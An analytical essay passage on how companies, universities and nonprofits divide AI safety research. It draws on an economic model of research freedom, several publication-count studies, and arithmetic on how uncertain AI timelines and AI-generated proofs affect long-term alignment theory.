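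A company can also offer researchers some freedom. 3M and Google reportedly let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. But the company keeps the right to intervene, and in the model its managers do so more often as a project gets closer to paying off. Anthropic's interpretability team would fit this pattern if it moved to an 18-month horizon more because of the company's needs than because of slow progress.

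The model has no separate category for a nonprofit such as ARC, whose staff join because they want to work on its question. One way to add it is to raise α in the first stage from 0.5 to 0.9. Freedom is then worth 1.15 instead of 0.50, and direction is worth 0.81 instead of −1.19. Freedom is still worth more, but it matters much less who chooses the projects, because the staff would nearly always do the useful one anyway. A company that recruited such people would also find the first stage worth paying for, which may partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic could start long-term safety teams.

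Researchers who want to solve a problem may still not know which project will help. MIRI's staff were as committed as anyone, yet their leaders judged the 2017 programme a failure. Managers may not know either. If experts disagree about which project is useful, a company's choice may be no better than the scientist's own, and the company has to pay extra to impose it.

Another assumption of the model is that whoever owns an idea collects its full value. A company that worked out how to align any AI system could not, because most of the benefit would go to people who never bought its products. V would therefore be smaller for the company than for society, and its managers would have less reason to pay for the work at any stage.

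### Safety papers from companies and universities

*The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a later paper on mouse genetics by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, used the model to predict that private researchers would focus on late-stage projects. The equivalent in AI safety is work that improves the next AI model, and publication records offer a rough test of the prediction.

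*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It assigns each paper to the category that fits it best.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
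| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

The largest category fits the prediction well, because training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful as well as safer. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the category's ready-to-use methods. They thought managers would be less interested in techniques that still needed years of research, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

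"Safety by design" means replacing today's training methods with something safer from the start. It includes agent foundations and the kind of mathematical guarantee that ARIA set out to develop. Delaney and colleagues thought such work might progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists or universities. Its main backers are outside the companies. ARIA funded work on the guarantees, and Canada and Germany are funding LawZero's alternative to ordinary language models.

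Interpretability fits the model less well, because it was the second-largest category even though its commercial benefits were indirect and hard to predict. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than ordinary corporate incentives. A few influential people, such as Chris Olah at Anthropic, can evidently get a company to fund research that would belong in a university under this model.

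Eighty papers is a small sample, and it leaves out any research the companies did not publish. The count of zero papers on interactions between AI systems is also misleading, because Google DeepMind has a team that works on game theory and groups of AI systems. Its relevant papers did not meet the study's criteria, in some cases because their titles lacked the right keywords.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the same three companies, plus Meta and Microsoft, with six leading American universities. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability, 795 academic and 383 corporate. When they divided the credit for each joint paper by its number of authors, these totals fell to 438 and 255. They then used an AI model to sort the papers into eight categories.

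Safety made up about 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Companies also had far more influence per paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on risks that arise once people are using a product. After adjusting for joint authorship, they found 53 academic papers and 8 company papers on misinformation, and 53 and 9 on medical uses. The numbers were nearly equal for hallucinations and similar errors, at 28 and 24, although the universities wrote more than twice as many papers overall. Customers notice such errors, so a company that reduces them has a better product to sell.

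Delaney and colleagues worried that companies neglect research that is years from use, while Strauss and colleagues complain that companies neglect products already on sale. Both can be right, because companies seem to publish most about models they are preparing to release, when safety research can still improve them. A study of an existing product's harms could help someone sue the company, and a new theory may not help anyone for ten years.

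Neither study tests whether universities do the early stages of research. Delaney and colleagues left universities out, and Strauss and colleagues had no category for basic theory. Strauss and colleagues searched only for papers with terms like "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, which would miss most mathematical work on ideal agents. Their alignment category combined work on quick ways to make a chatbot more helpful with studies of whether AI systems seek power. Their sample contained no independent nonprofits.

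### What newer counts show about theory

Two counts from 2026 do have a category for agent foundations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, excluding one conference's 2026 meeting, which had not yet taken place. It identified 2,328 safety papers, of which 657 were about interpretability and 27 about agent foundations.

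In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) argues that safety research ignores racial harm, and tests this by classifying papers from ten conferences. Of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 37 were on agent foundations. The annual number rose slightly, from six of 34 safety papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but the subject's share fell from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent because other safety research grew enormously.

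*A genealogy of AI safety* finds a similar shift over a longer period. It lists 323 events since 2005, such as new organisations, grants and papers. Foundations and strategy made up 67 per cent of events up to 2013 and 6 per cent from 2024 onwards, though the earlier figure is based on only nine events and the list covers recent years in more detail. Researchers and companies were mostly involved in technical safety, while government bodies and policy institutes were mostly involved in governance and building the field. ARIA and the UK's AI Security Institute have departed from the usual pattern for governments by funding mathematical theory.

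Conference counts probably understate the amount of theory. Garrabrant and colleagues needed more than 120 pages for logical induction, far too many for an ordinary conference paper, and Andrew Critch published his proof about cooperating programs in a logic journal. Some theorists publish mainly on forums, which neither conference count covers. But interpretability papers outnumber agent foundations papers by more than twenty to one, so these omissions would have to be very large to change the overall comparison.

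Academic AI safety research has grown mainly through people outside the organisations and funders usually associated with the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found a link to one of these organisations or funders in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 it could check from 2026. The newcomers have mostly joined the popular subjects, whereas this growth should have produced more theory if universities specialised in the earliest stages of research. In Silva's count, interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) account for 72 per cent of safety papers.

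In Aghion and colleagues' model of academic freedom, academics can all choose the same topic, because the model assumes that scientists working on the same stage of research have the same tastes. If a thousand academics are free to choose their topics and all find language models interesting, they will all write about language models. Aghion and colleagues also wondered whether rewarding citations would encourage fads. A university protects researchers who want to work on unpopular questions, but it doesn't ensure that there are any.

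Companies may also influence what academics find interesting. *Brainrot* (2026) found that the main topics of technology companies' safety initiatives were similar to those of papers at leading AI conferences, and suggested that industry has shifted the focus of academic research. The similarity doesn't show which group influenced the other, since both could have been responding to the same new products.

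What an organisation studies depends on its facilities as well as its interests. Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers used automated measurements and only about 1 per cent studied people, compared with more than 10 per cent of papers on AI ethics. One practical reason, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with experts, is that companies and nonprofits often lack the formal ethics review that experiments on people, especially risky ones, require. Universities may therefore be left to study questions such as whether people get worse at spotting an AI system's mistakes as they come to rely on it, even if a nonprofit cares more about the answer.

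These counts depend heavily on how researchers assign credit. Google DeepMind led 42 of the conference safety papers but had at least one author on 107. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, from January 2026, estimated that safety's share of Anthropic's publications was falling. A reader pointed out that the count had left out a separate website where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. Another objected that companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models, so safety's share of publications can't show how they divide their effort.

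The evidence is therefore fairly good that companies favour safety work they can use soon. It is much weaker on whether universities study the longer-term questions that companies leave aside, and the growth figures suggest that most academics don't.

### An uncertain deadline

Expecting advanced AI soon gives any organisation a reason to avoid questions that take many years to answer. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that someone will build an AI system that answers a project's question first or makes the answer useless. If that chance is 5 per cent, a ten-year project has about a 60 per cent chance of finishing in time (0.95 to the power of ten). If it is 20 per cent, the project's chance falls to about 11 per cent.

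A two-year project would have a 90 per cent chance of finishing in time in the first case and a 64 per cent chance in the second. Ignoring its greater cost, the ten-year project would have to be worth one and a half times as much as the two-year project to have the same expected value in the first case, and six times as much in the second. A modest change in forecasts can therefore turn a sensible programme into a poor one, which MIRI's leaders partly concluded had happened to theirs.

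Nobody knows the true yearly chance, and a funder who is unsure about timelines has more reason to support slow work than one who is sure of the average forecast. If 5 and 20 per cent are equally likely, the ten-year project has a 35 per cent chance of finishing, the average of 60 per cent at the lower rate and 11 per cent at the higher. A planner who used the midpoint, 12.5 per cent a year, would get only 26 per cent. Using the midpoint gives too little weight to the possibility that there is plenty of time, which is when a long project is most likely to succeed.

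The calculation also treats an unfinished project as worthless. Defenders of theoretical work can fairly object, because a good definition, or a proof that some approach will never work, can be useful without the rest of the theory. Suppose half of the project's value depends on finishing and the rest builds up evenly, at 5 per cent of the full value for each completed year. With a 20 per cent yearly risk, the expected value is then about 23 per cent of the full value instead of 11 per cent.

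AI systems might be the ones to use these partial results. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to hand most alignment research to automated researchers, and other groups may do the same. People would still have to tell those systems what to look for and judge what they found. Someone with a partial theory of when a system can trust its successor could ask for the missing parts, and would be more likely to notice if the answer addressed an easier question instead.

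This defence works only if researchers write down their partial results and share them. MIRI kept most of the work from its 2017 programme private, so outsiders can't build on it. A later AI system might also reproduce ten years of human theory in a week. Having the theory already would then save only a week, unless people needed it to decide whether to trust the system. The case for starting now is therefore strongest for the concepts people would use to check an AI system's work, and weaker for long proofs that the system could supply itself.

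### Cheaper proofs

In 2026 AI greatly reduced the human effort needed for some of the hardest mathematics. In December, GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and that the proof of the main result had been checked by computer. The same week, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that the model's paper was five pages long, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

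Mathematicians already agreed on exact statements of both problems. Alignment theorists often have to find the exact statement first, and ARC still has to find one for the idea closest to its camera problem. Until someone decides what to prove, even an AI system that can prove almost anything is of limited use.

Suppose a ten-year project spends six years proving theorems and four years choosing definitions and checking whether they apply to real AI systems. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 years. If the risk of running out of time is 20 per cent each year, this raises the project's chance of finishing from 11 to 36 per cent. Instant proofs would raise it only to 41 per cent, because the other work would still take four years.

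AI could shorten those four years too. Theorists working on definitions spend much of their time finding out what each one implies. A researcher who can test ten candidate definitions in a week, and see that nine have absurd consequences, will probably find a good one sooner. Finding out whether a definition applies to a commercial neural network is harder to speed up, because that depends on experiments and on how companies build their next models.

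But the progress that speeds up proofs may also bring the deadline closer, so theorists could get far more done each year and still be less likely to finish in time. Before AI could do this kind of mathematics, the ten-year project might have faced a 5 per cent risk each year of the deadline arriving, which would have given it a 60 per cent chance of finishing. If that risk has now risen to 20 per cent, the faster version of the project has only a 36 per cent chance.

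Cheaper proofs could also change which organisations do theory. In the three-stage example, a company lost money on the first stage because it had to pay 2.8 for a scientist who might dislike the assigned work. An AI system doesn't need extra pay to work on an assigned problem. If using one cut the company's cost to 1, directing the first stage would be worth 0.61 instead of −1.19. That is slightly more than the 0.50 the university gained, at its old cost, by giving its scientist freedom. AI companies also have the strongest models, including some they have not released.

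Universities and nonprofits can also use AI, so their costs would fall too. A single theorist with access to a strong model may now be able to do work that once needed a small team, which would help independent researchers like those who left MIRI. Their main expense could shift from salaries to compute, and they would depend more on companies for access to the best models. Companies could use the same models to improve products, so whether they used their advantage for alignment theory would depend on how much their managers valued the results.

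Even when a proof checker confirms that a theorem is correct, funders would still have to judge whether it matters. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted the relevance of MIRI's theorems more than their correctness. Judging relevance will become more pressing if AI starts producing a hundred correct theorems a week.
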